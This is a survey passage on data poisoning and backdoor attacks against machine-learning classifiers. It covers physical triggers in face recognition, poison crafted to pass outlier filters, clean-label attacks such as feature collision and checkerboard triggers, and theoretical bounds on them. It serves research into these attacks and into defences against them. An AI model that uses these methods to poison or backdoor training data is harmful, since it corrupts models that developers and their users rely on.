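In image recognition, the attacker can use a real object as the trigger. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, some without a trigger and some with one of seven: coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. The poisoned photographs were unedited but had false labels. When 25% of the training set was poisoned, six of the triggers made one face recognition network name the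 attacker's chosen person in at least 98% of cases. That share is large, but it amounted to only about 140 photographs because the training set was small.

Earrings worked as a trigger only 69% of the time, because the network relied little on anything outside the face. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, success fell to 81%. A physical trigger therefore works better in a part of the image that the model relies on. The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger, because networks trained on pictures with digitally inserted sunglasses or bandanas responded to real ones about as reliably.

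The attacker may not need to edit pictures. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large public image collections for objects that often appear alongside many others. If many photographs of tables also show a pencil, relabelling those photographs "chair" turns the pencil into a trigger. Models trained on these pictures behaved like models trained on photographs taken for the purpose.

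Physical triggers can also be harder to find than digital ones. In the 2020 study, a defence that looks for unusual patterns inside the network detected only about 40% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without them lowered the attack's success by less than 2%. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for working out which object is the trigger in a compromised network. The right object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

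In a targeted attack, the poison can stay digital while the target is a physical object. Earlier work tested whether the model misclassified the same photograph the attacker had used to design the poison. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker ten photographs of each car from different angles and tested the attack on the roughly 90 others. An established method adjusts the poison so that training on it pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with a false label. When the attacker had only one photograph, this method rarely worked for views from other angles.

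Chen and colleagues matched the strength of the push as well as its direction. With ten photographs and 1% of the training images poisoned, the success rate on unseen views rose from 30–82%, depending on the network, to 76–90%. In a harder test, they photographed five other objects in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. The attacker had 20 photographs of each, and the attack succeeded 55% of the time.

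### Borderline cases

A very rare input is still valid, and its rarity can help the attacker. Severi and colleagues tested one strategy that fills the trigger with the rarest values in the data and another that copies a combination many harmless programs share. With triggers built from the 17 editable features, the decision-tree detector caught 59% of the malware with the rare trigger and 83% with the common one. But an outlier filter removed all 6,000 poisoned programs with the rare trigger and only 204 of those with the common one. Both sets of programs were valid, so the common trigger was less effective against the detector because it had to look ordinary.

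A program padded with unused bytes is also valid, because it runs exactly as before. But the padding has no effect if the victim strips unused bytes before extracting features, because this restores the original program. Similarly, Pierazzi and colleagues note that a check for unused permissions could remove those added to an Android manifest.

Whether a photograph with altered pixels is valid depends on how the victim collects data. If the victim downloads images from the web, someone could upload any grid of permitted pixel values as an image file. If the victim takes all the pictures with its own cameras, the attacker has to change the scene, and the altered photographs used by Chen and colleagues would not be valid.

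### The cost in each domain

For image files from the web, the attacker has to do little more than keep pixels within their normal range to make a valid input. For pictures from the victim's own cameras, the attacker needs access to the scene during data collection and has to put a real object in view, in a place that affects the model. No experiment described here measured how hard that access is to get. For spam filters that only record which words are present, valid inputs should also be easy to make, since anyone can write an email with any set of words.

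Keeping poison valid takes more effort for software but is still feasible. Severi and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs about twice as much poison, a tool for editing programs, and enough files to discard many of them. Their comparison understates the full effect of requiring valid inputs, because even their unrestricted attacker could use only values that occur in real programs.

The need for valid inputs limits attackers most when other people create the records. Attackers can influence what others write about a software flaw or which blacklists an organization appears on, but they can't change the flaw's severity or the organization's size. Adding more poison helps only if there are enough suitable records to alter, and the exploit predictor's data often had too few.

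## Poison that passes statistical outlier tests

An email that lists every word in the dictionary is valid, but it looks nothing like the other emails in a training set, so a short program could find and delete it. Many data sanitization filters score each sample by how unusual it is and discard those with the highest scores. An attacker who expects such a filter has a smaller feasible set, because the poison must be both valid and ordinary enough to pass the filter.

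### Why filters looked like a good answer

Outlier filters worked well in early tests. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) filtered out poison from attacks that move each point to wherever it most harms a linear classifier. These attacks keep every feature within its valid range but don't limit how unusual the point may be. The poisoned points were so different from genuine data that filtering undid much of the damage. Flipping the labels of real samples did less harm to an unprotected classifier, but the flipped samples were much harder to detect, so label flipping did more harm than the other attacks once the filter was in place.

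Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined poison aimed at LASSO, a linear method that also selects which features to use. When they replicated an earlier attack, the poisoned point moved until it reached the edge of the permitted region, and the attack's designers had drawn that edge arbitrarily. If the region is small, the point does little harm, and if it is large, a simple outlier test finds the point. They proposed that the attacker should maximize

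$$W(x)-\phi\,\Lambda(x),$$

where $W$ is the damage, $\Lambda$ measures how much the point $x$ looks like an outlier, and $\phi$ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. In the simplest version, $\Lambda$ is infinite if the nearest training sample is further away than some threshold, and zero otherwise. The point can then move freely as long as it stays close to a real sample.

Both papers start from a plausible argument that harmful poison must look anomalous. A small number of poisoned samples can change a model only if each has a strong effect. A sample with a strong effect must differ from the clean data, since one that resembles it would only teach the model what it learns anyway. Samples that differ get high scores in an outlier test, so a filter that discards a few percent of the data should remove the harmful poison with little loss of clean data.

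### Five filters and what they assume

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this argument with five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Below, $c_y$ is the centroid of class $y$, the average of all training inputs with that label.

- The distance filter scores a sample by its distance from its class centroid, $\lVert x-c_y\rVert_2$. It relies on poison lying far out, in any direction.
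- The slab filter, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) proposed in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measures distance only along the line between the two centroids: $\lvert(c_{+}-c_{-})^{\top}(x-c_y)\rvert$. It relies on harmful poison being out of place in the direction that separates the classes.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, poison included, and scores each sample by its loss. It relies on the model fitting poison badly even after training on it.
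- The low-rank filter finds the main directions in which the data vary, using a method called singular value decomposition, and scores a sample by how much of it lies outside them. It relies on clean data varying in a limited number of ways that poison doesn't share.
- The nearest-neighbour filter scores a sample by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. It relies on poisoned samples being isolated.

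In the experiments, each filter discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class. Write $s_\beta(x,y)$ for the score and $\tau_y$ for the cutoff, where $\beta$ stands for whatever the filter calculates from the data, such as the centroids. The attacker's feasible set is

$$F_\beta=\{(x,y)\;:\;x\text{ is a valid input and }s_\beta(x,y)<\tau_y\}.$$

For spam, this means that a poisoned email must have whole-number word counts and also score below the cutoff.

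Filters like these can let an attacker shift the mean much further when the data have many features. In the earlier example with a single number per sample, a filter limited the shift to 0.03. Suppose instead that each clean sample has 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical sample lies about 100 from the centroid, because its squared features add up to about 10,000. A poisoned sample can therefore differ from the centroid by 100 in a single feature and be no further away than a typical clean sample. If 1% of the samples are poisoned this way, the mean of that feature moves by one standard deviation. The slab filter prevents this only along the line between the centroids.

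### Placing poisoned samples close together

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. If an attacker inserts six identical samples, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six get the lowest possible score, however far they are from the clean data.

Concentrating the poison also helps it pass two of the other filters. When many poisoned samples point in the same direction, the low-rank filter is more likely to include that direction among the main ones it finds. The loss filter's model is more likely to fit a cluster than an isolated point, because fitting one sample in the cluster also fits the rest, and their loss is then low.

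An attacker might expect to pay for this by needing more poison than if the samples could be spread out. Koh and colleagues proved that this isn't so under three conditions:

1. The victim trains a support vector machine or logistic regression to separate two classes, minimizing an average loss with a penalty on large parameters.
2. The feasible set is fixed in advance and doesn't change with the poison.
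3. For each class, the permitted inputs form a convex set, which means that every point on a straight line between two permitted inputs is also permitted.

Suppose some set of $m$ permitted poisoned samples makes training end at parameters $\theta$. By the theorem, an attacker can reach the same $\theta$ with $m$ or fewer samples placed at only two distinct points, one in each class, though the number of copies at each point may have to be a fraction.

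In the proof for the support vector machine, a poisoned sample with a hinge loss above zero contributes $-yx$ to the gradient of the total loss, and a sample well beyond the margin contributes nothing. Only the sum of the poison's contributions affects where training ends, so the attacker can replace every poisoned sample in one class that has a loss above zero with the average of those samples. The sum stays the same, the average is a permitted input because the set is convex, and its loss is still above zero. In one dimension, for example, two poisoned samples at 1 and 3 have the same effect as two copies of 2. The number of copies can be fractional because a sample exactly on the margin can contribute a fraction of $-yx$. In logistic regression, samples contribute unequally, so the proof uses a weighted average and shows that this never requires more copies than the number of samples replaced.

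The experiments don't meet all these conditions. Four of the filters have convex feasible sets once they are fixed. The nearest-neighbour filter doesn't, but identical copies pass it anyway. The filters also learn from the poisoned data, so the feasible set changes with the attack. Koh and colleagues argue that it usually changes in the attacker's favour, for the same reasons that clusters look normal to the filters. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy and keep the cluster tight. For a support vector machine with $k$ classes, the theorem's counterpart requires up to $k(k-1)$ distinct points, or 90 for the ten digit classes.

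### Searching inside the feasible set

Clusters don't help against filters that depend only on the centroids, because a small amount of poison barely moves an average over thousands of samples. Against the distance and slab filters, the attacker has to solve the usual two-level problem, choosing inputs within the feasible set $F_\beta$ that maximize the loss on test data. To make the search manageable, the attacker calculates $\beta$ from the clean data alone and assumes that the filter will discard no clean samples. Koh and colleagues developed three attacks based on this scheme.

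The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss, like the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues, but it optimizes only two distinct points and moves them back to the nearest permitted input after every step. Each step requires a computationally intensive estimate of how the trained model would respond, and the search can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

The KKT attack is model-targeted, which means that it aims for harmful parameters chosen in advance. To get these "decoy parameters" $\theta_d$, the attacker trains on the clean data together with copies of test samples whose labels have been switched. The resulting model makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, so a small amount of poison has a chance of producing it. The attacker then solves

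$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\;\big\lVert g+\varepsilon_+\nabla\ell(\theta_d;x_+,+1)+\varepsilon_-\nabla\ell(\theta_d;x_-,-1)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the clean gradient at $\theta_d$, including the penalty, and $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ divide the poison between the two classes, each as a fraction of the clean sample count. If the minimum is zero, the poison cancels the clean gradient and training ends exactly at the decoy. For a support vector machine and a convex feasible set, a standard solver can find the best pair of points for each division quickly. The name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which generalize the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum.

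The min-max attack builds on a method by Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeatedly finds the permitted sample with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the poison and updates the model. With little poison, the original method tended to pick samples that the trained model never fitted, so they did little damage and the loss filter removed them. The min-max attack also requires each poisoned sample to have a low loss under the decoy parameters. If training moves the model towards the decoy, the poisoned samples then have a low loss under the trained model and pass the loss filter.

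### Word counts have to be whole numbers

All three attacks adjust features in small steps, which can produce an email that contains a word 1.3 times. Rounding every count to the nearest whole number would systematically shift the point the attacker chose. Randomised rounding avoids this shift on average. A count of 1.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, so its expected value is still 1.3.

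Its expected square, however, is

$$0.7\cdot1^2+0.3\cdot2^2=1.9,$$

whereas $1.3^2$ is only 1.69. Squared distances are sums of squares, so rounding adds 0.21 on average for each such feature. With 100 of them, the squared distance from the centroid grows by 21, which can push an email that was just inside the distance filter's limit over it.

Steinhardt and colleagues had dealt with this by aiming for a stricter limit than the real one, which left the attacker fewer options. Koh and colleagues instead limited the expected squared distance after rounding. The expected square follows a straight line between neighbouring whole numbers (for example, from 1 at a count of 1 to 4 at a count of 2), so a solver can handle the limit as a set of linear constraints. The solutions also tend to have counts already close to whole numbers. Random rounding can still put an individual email over the limit.

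Rounding also breaks up clusters, because different copies of the same point round differently. The attack therefore generates fewer rounded emails and inserts each one two or three times.

### How much damage got past the filters

The main experiments used support vector machines and two text datasets. The Enron training set has 4,137 emails with 5,116 word features, and a model trained on the clean data misclassifies 2.9% of the test emails. The IMDB training set has 25,000 film reviews with 89,527 features, and the clean model's error is 11.9%. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data, about 124 emails or 750 reviews, raised the error to 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB.

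The table compares the attacks on Enron. Koh and colleagues ran the five filters separately against each attack and counted only the lowest resulting error, so none of the filters reduced the error below the figure shown.

| Attack | Error when the attacker knows the test emails (%) | Error when the attacker doesn't (%) | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3 | 10.9 | 286 minutes |
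| KKT | 22.5 | 16.5 | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7 | 19.0 | 28 minutes |

The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB. It also lost the most effectiveness when the attacker had to use the training emails in place of the test emails, probably because it tailors the poison to the particular test set.

The filters differed most against attacks that weren't designed for all of them. An older form of the influence attack kept its poisoned points within the limits of the distance and slab filters but optimized each one separately, which left them scattered. The loss and low-rank filters removed many of these points and kept the error on Enron to 11% or less. The loss filter also held the min-max attack to 10.0% error when the attacker left out the decoy parameters. By contrast, the slab filter reduced the damage from the influence attack by only a few percentage points. On the ten-digit task,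 the full min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% on clean data to 15.2% against the distance filter and 13.7% against the loss filter.

Label flipping added only 2 percentage points of error on Enron, even though the attacker had to pass only the distance filter. Paudice and colleagues had found that label flipping did more harm than other attacks when the data was filtered, but those other attacks were not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who controls only the labels is at a clear disadvantage to one who optimizes the inputs to pass the filters.

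The attack did much less damage on some datasets. With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, and had no appreciable effect on telling 1s from 7s. Steinhardt and colleagues had already calculated approximate upper limits on the error for these two tasks, assuming distance and slab filters that know the true centroids. Even with 30% poison, the limits were 7% on the digits and 10% on the dogs and fish. On IMDB, one of their attacks got past the same filters with 3% poison and raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart.

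A real defender has to estimate the centroids from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues shifted one centroid enough to rotate the slab, so points far outside the original limits became acceptable. The error on the digits then reached 40%. With 5% poison or less, they could still show the digits were safe. This fits the Enron result, where recalculating the filter during the search made the influence attack only slightly stronger.

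### Regularisation can make things worse

Regularisation, the penalty on large parameters that developers add to the training loss, limits how much any single sample can change a model, so it looks like an easy defence. Koh and colleagues varied the victim's penalty from a tenth to ten times the strength that the attacker had planned for.

Against the distance filter, error generally rose as the regularisation penalty got stronger. The filter doesn't depend on the model, so the same poisoned emails passed each time and only their effect changed. A strongly regularised model is less able to fit both the clean emails and the poison, so fitting the poison makes it less accurate on clean emails. This suggests the attacks don't work by exploiting overfitting, since a stronger penalty would then have weakened them. With the weakest penalty, error fell below 10% under the influence attack but still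 reached 22% under the min-max attack.

A stronger penalty can help the loss filter, though, because it changes which samples the model fits well, so some poison that previously passed now has a high loss. Demontis and colleagues found that less regularisation made image classifiers easier to poison, which is the opposite of the Enron result. Koh and colleagues point out that those classifiers had no filter and only a few training samples per feature.

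### Where the argument about anomalous poison fails

The poisoned emails in these experiments differ from the clean data in their labels or in their combinations of words, which is consistent with the premise that poison must differ to do harm. But the results show that a sample can differ in a harmful way without getting a high score in an outlier test.

One reason poisoned samples can pass an outlier test is that a sample's score can depend on the other poisoned samples. Frederickson and colleagues weighed the strength of an attack point against how easy it is to detect. This trade-off applies to an isolated point, but a hundred copies of the same strange email all have close neighbours, so they may not look like outliers. Outlier tests suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty measurements, whereas an attacker can choose all the poisoned samples together.

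Harmful poison can also pass a filter calculated from clean data alone, because clean text varies so much that the limits have to be wide enough to include very harmful points. The hinge loss then amplifies their effect, since one poisoned sample with a large loss can weigh as much as many ordinary errors. With 3% poison, a learner that minimized the number of errors directly would make at most 3 percentage points more errors on the clean training set, whereas the min-max attack added about 21 points to the test error of a learner using hinge loss.

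Poison that evades a filter usually does less damage. For photographs of dogs and fish, Suya and colleagues found that combining distance and slab filters reduced the error added by poisoning from 8.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

Koh and colleagues doubt that outlier tests would stop poisoning even with a perfect statistical model of the clean data, because for many ordinary distributions an attacker can shift the averages substantially with samples that look typical.

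### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in the main experiments knew the clean training data, the test data, the training procedure and all five filters. The test data helped but was not essential, as the table shows. Knowing the victim's model mattered more against the loss filter, which greatly reduced the damage when the victim used logistic regression instead of a support vector machine, or made only one pass through the data. The attacks still worked against the other four filters in these cases. An attacker unsure of the model would have to aim for a lower loss on the poisoned samples, which leaves fewer harmful samples to choose from.

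Koh and colleagues attacked only linear models, for which training has a single best solution that the attacker can predict. A neural network can end up with different parameters each time it is trained, and they left open whether their attacks would work on one. They also didn't test the attacks against the filters that developers use for deep networks or web text, or against defenders who have a trusted set of clean samples for comparison. Human reviewers might also help, because the attacks put no limit on how wrong a label may look to a person. Someone reading the 124 poisoned emails might notice that many are in the wrong class.

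## Poison with correct labels

Someone who reviews a training set can spot an obvious spam email with the label "legitimate". In clean-label poisoning there is no such mistake to find. If $h(x)$ is the label a careful human would give the input $x$, the feasible set is

$$F_{\text{clean}}=\{(x,h(x))\;:\;x\text{ is a valid input}\}.$$

The attacker chooses only the input, and the label follows from it.

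Some attackers have to use correctly labeled poison because they can't set the labels themselves. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who puts images on the web and waits for a bot to collect them and for the victim's staff to label them. If the staff see something other than what the attacker intended, they will give the image a different label and the attack may fail.

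Other attackers can attach any label but expect someone to check it. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested how easily a check exposes false labels. They planted 100 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images. Among the 300 training images whose labels the classifier rated least probable, more than 20 were poisoned images with plainly wrong labels. An attacker who wants to pass such a check can still use a doubtful label, at the risk that a reviewer will object to it.

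### Feature collision

The early layers of an image classifier turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called its features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on these features. Developers with few images of their own often use a form of transfer learning in which they take a public network, freeze its early layers and train only the last one. An attacker who knows which public network the victim uses can calculate $f$ exactly.

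Shafahi and colleagues use this knowledge in an attack called feature collision:

1. The attacker picks a target $t$, for example a photograph of a fish that the victim's model should classify as a dog.
2. The attacker picks a base image $b$, an ordinary photograph of a dog.
3. The attacker searches for a poisoned image $p$ that looks like the base but has the features of the target:

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2.$$

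4. The search starts at $b$ and alternates between two moves. One changes the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's, and the other pulls the image part of the way back towards $b$. A larger $\beta$ makes the second pull stronger.
5. A labeller sees a dog and labels the image "dog". The victim then trains the last layer on it.

When the early layers are frozen, training can't change $f$, so the poison and the target fish keep nearly the same features. If $w$ is the last layer's weight vector for telling dogs from fish, the scores of the two images differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert f(p)-f(t)\rVert$. Once training has moved the poison to the dog side of the decision boundary by more than this amount, the fish is on the dog side too. The fish isn't in the training set, so its correct label has no effect on training.

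Shafahi and colleagues trained the last layer of a public network on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%, while accuracy on clean test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still succeeded every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 of its 255 brightness levels. But they note that this task was unusually favourable to the attacker. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so training could fit every image, including the poison.

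### Why training the whole network takes more poison

A single poisoned image failed when the victim trained all the layers. The base image was a frog, the target was an aeroplane, and the victim was a small pretrained network. Before the final training, the poison and the target had nearly the same features. Afterwards the poison was back among the frogs in feature space, and the target was still among the aeroplanes. The attack had exploited a flaw in the early layers, and training on the correctly labelled poison repaired it. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees on average when the other layers were frozen.

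To stop the network from separating the two images, Shafahi and colleagues laid a faint copy of the target over each base image, replacing $b$ with $0.3\,t+0.7\,b$ before the search. The poison then contains some of the target's real visual features. They also used 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image, so that the network would have to find features that distinguish the target from all of them.

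These 50 images, 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training set, made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack made the network classify randomly chosen aeroplanes as frogs 53% of the time. The rate was 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. A fainter overlay of 20% worked less well. The researchers removed the search, the overlay and the variety of base images one at a time, and found that the attack needed all three.

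### Surrounding the target

Feature collision becomes unreliable when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, because two images with matching features in one network may have quite different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore place several poisoned images around the target instead of on top of it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, looks for poisoned images $p_1,\dots,p_k$ of one class whose features average out to the target's:

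$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1.$$

If the target lies inside the shape that the poisoned images span, every linear classifier that assigns all of those images to the class "ship" also assigns the target to it. This is because the target's score for each class is a weighted average of the poisoned images' scores, with the same weights for every class. If "ship" has the highest score for each poisoned image, it also has the highest average. Conversely, if the target lies outside that shape, some linear classifier separates it from the poisoned images.

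The attacker trains surrogate models and searches for poison that surrounds or nearly surrounds the target in all of them. The weights $c_j$ may differ between surrogates, which makes this much easier than matching the target's features in every one. Zhu and colleagues altered five ship photographs, 1% of the 500 images on which the victim trained the last layer. They tried to get eight networks to classify 50 different frogs as ships. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any network, while Convex Polytope reached or came close to 50% against most of them.

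Surrounding the target only in the last layer's features almost never worked when the victim trained all the layers. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded it in the features of several layers at once. Success rose above 60% against networks of the same types as the surrogates, but remained low against a network with a very different design.

Convex Polytope does not push the target further in once it is just inside the shape, so a slightly different network may put it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes every weight at $1/k$, which puts the target at the centre and removes the slowest step, the search for the weights. With ten poisoned images and a victim that trained only the last layer, the success rate rose from 51% to 58%, and the time to make the poison fell from 603 minutes to seven. The gain was larger when the victim trained all the layers, at up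 to 27 percentage points averaged over eight networks.

More poisoned images helped, but beyond a certain point larger pixel changes helped little. Going from three poisoned images to ten raised the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 28% to 58%. With five images, raising the perturbation bound from 0.01 to 0.05 increased success from 4.5% to 40%, but a bound of 0.3 brought only 43%. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack usually failed because some clean frogs had features very close to the target's. Extra poisoned ships can outnumber those frogs, but larger changes to the same five ships don't add to their number. Success for both attacks fell to 20–25% when the surrogates and the victim's network had learned their features from entirely different images.

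### A trigger on correctly labelled images

A backdoor attack needs few poisoned images if their labels can be wrong. Turner and colleagues added the trigger from *BadNets*, a small pattern in the corner, to CIFAR-10 images and gave them false labels. About 75 of these images (0.15% of the training set) were enough for the attack to work. When they added the trigger only to images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, the attack essentially stopped working. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, its success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

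A network tends to learn a trigger only weakly when the images containing it are correctly labelled. It can classify a photograph of an aeroplane from the wings and the sky, with or without a pattern in the corner. Once the loss on that photograph is close to zero, its gradient is too, and training gives the pattern hardly any weight. In a mislabelled photograph, by contrast, the pattern is the only feature that predicts the label.

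Turner and colleagues fixed the attack by making the poisoned images harder to classify. Before adding the trigger, they changed the pixels within a perturbation bound to maximize the loss of a separate, already trained model. This makes the correct label harder to learn from the natural features, so the victim's network has to rely more on the trigger. With 75 poisoned aeroplane images, the success rate rose from almost zero to more than 70% for the medium and large bounds they tried.

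They also used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class, but this worked less well than changing pixels to maximize the loss. Their proposed explanation is that the trigger has to outweigh the clear features of a real image, such as a frog, at test time, and blending doesn't train the network for this because it mostly smooths features away. The pixel changes add misleading features of other classes, so a network that fits these images learns to give the trigger more weight than those features. Random noise had a similar limitation, as a little made the attack stronger but a lot made it weaker.

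An attacker can also look for images that are already hard to classify. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) lists measures that researchers have used to select them, including a sample's loss and how often a model forgets it during training.

### Triggers designed without training data

Making images harder isn't the only solution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, leave the content of the images alone and choose a trigger that differs as much as possible from the ways natural images vary. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If $g_i$, a number between −1 and 1, is the trigger's value at pixel $i$, they maximize

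$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\text{ neighbours}}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each difference is largest when one neighbour is 1 and the other −1, and a checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once. The attacker therefore brightens every other pixel by a small amount and darkens the rest. Designing the trigger takes no training images, no surrogate model and no search, though the attacker still needs images from the chosen class to put it on.

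The table compares this trigger with the best of the earlier clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues ran with the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on pixel changes. Each pixel could change by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels, or 16 for ImageNet-100.

| Dataset | Poison count | Share of training set | Share of chosen class | Success (%) | Best earlier attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
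| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4 | 11.4 |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet-100 (larger photographs) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8 | 57.7 |

Part of this advantage comes from the small poison counts. The attack by Turner and colleagues scored only 0.6% on CIFAR-10 here with 20 poisoned images. They also had little success with 20 images, the lowest count in their own experiments. The ImageNet-100 result looks less practical when measured by class, since the attacker has to alter two fifths of the images in the chosen class.

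Still, 20 correctly labelled and easily recognizable images were enough on CIFAR-10, and even a single one gave a 74% success rate. A network can therefore learn a trigger even from images that are easy to recognize. Success also depends heavily on the trigger's pattern. In otherwise identical tests on CIFAR-10, random noise gave a success rate of 0.6% and a checkerboard of two-pixel-wide squares gave 34%.

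With 20 poisoned images, the fine pattern succeeded only 36% and 50% of the time on two transformer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Strongly blurring the test images cut success on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, although the attacker could bring it back up to 51–71% by using the coarser squares and 100 poisoned images.

### The price compared with wrong labels

Requiring correct labels can't make the best attack stronger, and it makes a fixed, simple trigger much less effective. *Narcissus* (2022) compared two standard triggers with correct and with wrong labels, using the same share of poisoned images in each case, such as 0.05% (25 images) on CIFAR-10. Correct labels lowered the success rate by more than 76%. The checkerboard results suggest that a better trigger can recover much of this loss on some datasets, but it might also help an attacker who uses wrong labels. *HalluProbe* (2026),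 a paper on detecting backdoors in models that process images and text, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker but harder to notice.

The added difficulty of using correct labels is easier to see in targeted attacks. An attacker who controls labels can add the target itself with a false label, and a network that fits all its training data will then misclassify it. With correct labels, Shafahi and colleagues needed one carefully made image when the network's early layers were frozen, and about 50 for a 60% chance of success when they weren't.

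Text adds a difficulty because a trigger can change what a sentence means. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this as the main reason clean-label attacks on text are hard, because the trigger has to fit the original wording without distorting it.

### What correct samples can do to a learner

The malicious-noise limit of Kearns and Li depends on false labels. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) ask what an attacker can achieve with only correct labels. They assume that the classifiers the learner considers include one, $h^*$, that labels every input correctly. The attacker knows $h^*$, the clean training set $S$ and the target $x$, and may add any number of correctly labelled samples.

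Such an attacker can't much raise the overall error of a learner that fits all its training data. The learner's classifier must still fit the $m$ clean samples, and any classifier that does has an error of at most roughly $d/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. For linear classifiers with $n$ features, $d = n+1$.

The attacker can still choose which mistakes the learner makes. Blum and colleagues measure this with the attackable rate, the probability that a randomly drawn test input is one the attacker could get misclassified:

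$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{some correctly labelled }P\text{ makes the learner trained on }S\cup P\text{ misclassify }x\big].$$

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them are negative. One learner predicts "positive" inside the longest interval that contains no negative sample. With 99 random samples, the longest gap covers about 5% of the line on average, so the error is about 5%. But an attacker who wants a particular $x$ misclassified can add negative samples to all the other gaps until the one around $x$ is the longest, so the attackable rate is 100%. A learner that always chooses the smallest positive interval fits the data just as well, and no correct sample can make it misclassify anything in this example.

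For linear classifiers with two or more features, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if clean data may lie right at the boundary. In the proof for three dimensions, the clean samples are all positive and lie on the circle where the true boundary cuts a sphere. The attacker adds the same number of samples, correctly labeled negative, on a mirror-image circle that touches the first only at the target. The learner then has one positive and one negative circle, and no way to determine which contains the clean data. The target is positive in one case and negative in the other, so any learner gets the target wrong half the time.

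A margin, meaning an empty strip between the classes, makes protection possible but expensive. One learner that Blum and colleagues propose covers the space with small balls and labels a test input like a training sample in the same ball. For a margin of width $\gamma$, this can take $(2/\gamma)^n$ balls, and the clean data have to reach all those that matter. Some exponential cost is unavoidable. For $\gamma=1/8$ and more than 256 features, there are distributions on which any learner needs more than

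$$m=\frac{e^{(n-1)/128}}{192\,\varepsilon}$$

clean samples to keep the attackable rate at or below $\varepsilon$. For a rate of 1%, this is about 1,550 samples with 1,025 features and 4.6 million with 2,049. Without an attacker, the number needed grows only in proportion to $n$.

An attacker can make a support vector machine misclassify a target by adding just one correctly labeled sample. When the data has many dimensions, randomly scattered positive samples are all far from any given positive target. The attacker adds a negative sample just across the true boundary, closer to the target than any clean positive sample, and the machine then classifies the target as negative.

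If the attacker can add at most $t$ poison samples, the clean data needed grow roughly as $dt/\varepsilon$, which is only linear in the number of features. To achieve this, the learner can split the training data at random into $10t+1$ blocks, train one classifier on each and take a majority vote. At most $t$ blocks contain poison, so the vote is wrong only if at least $4t+1$ of the classifiers trained on clean blocks are also wrong.

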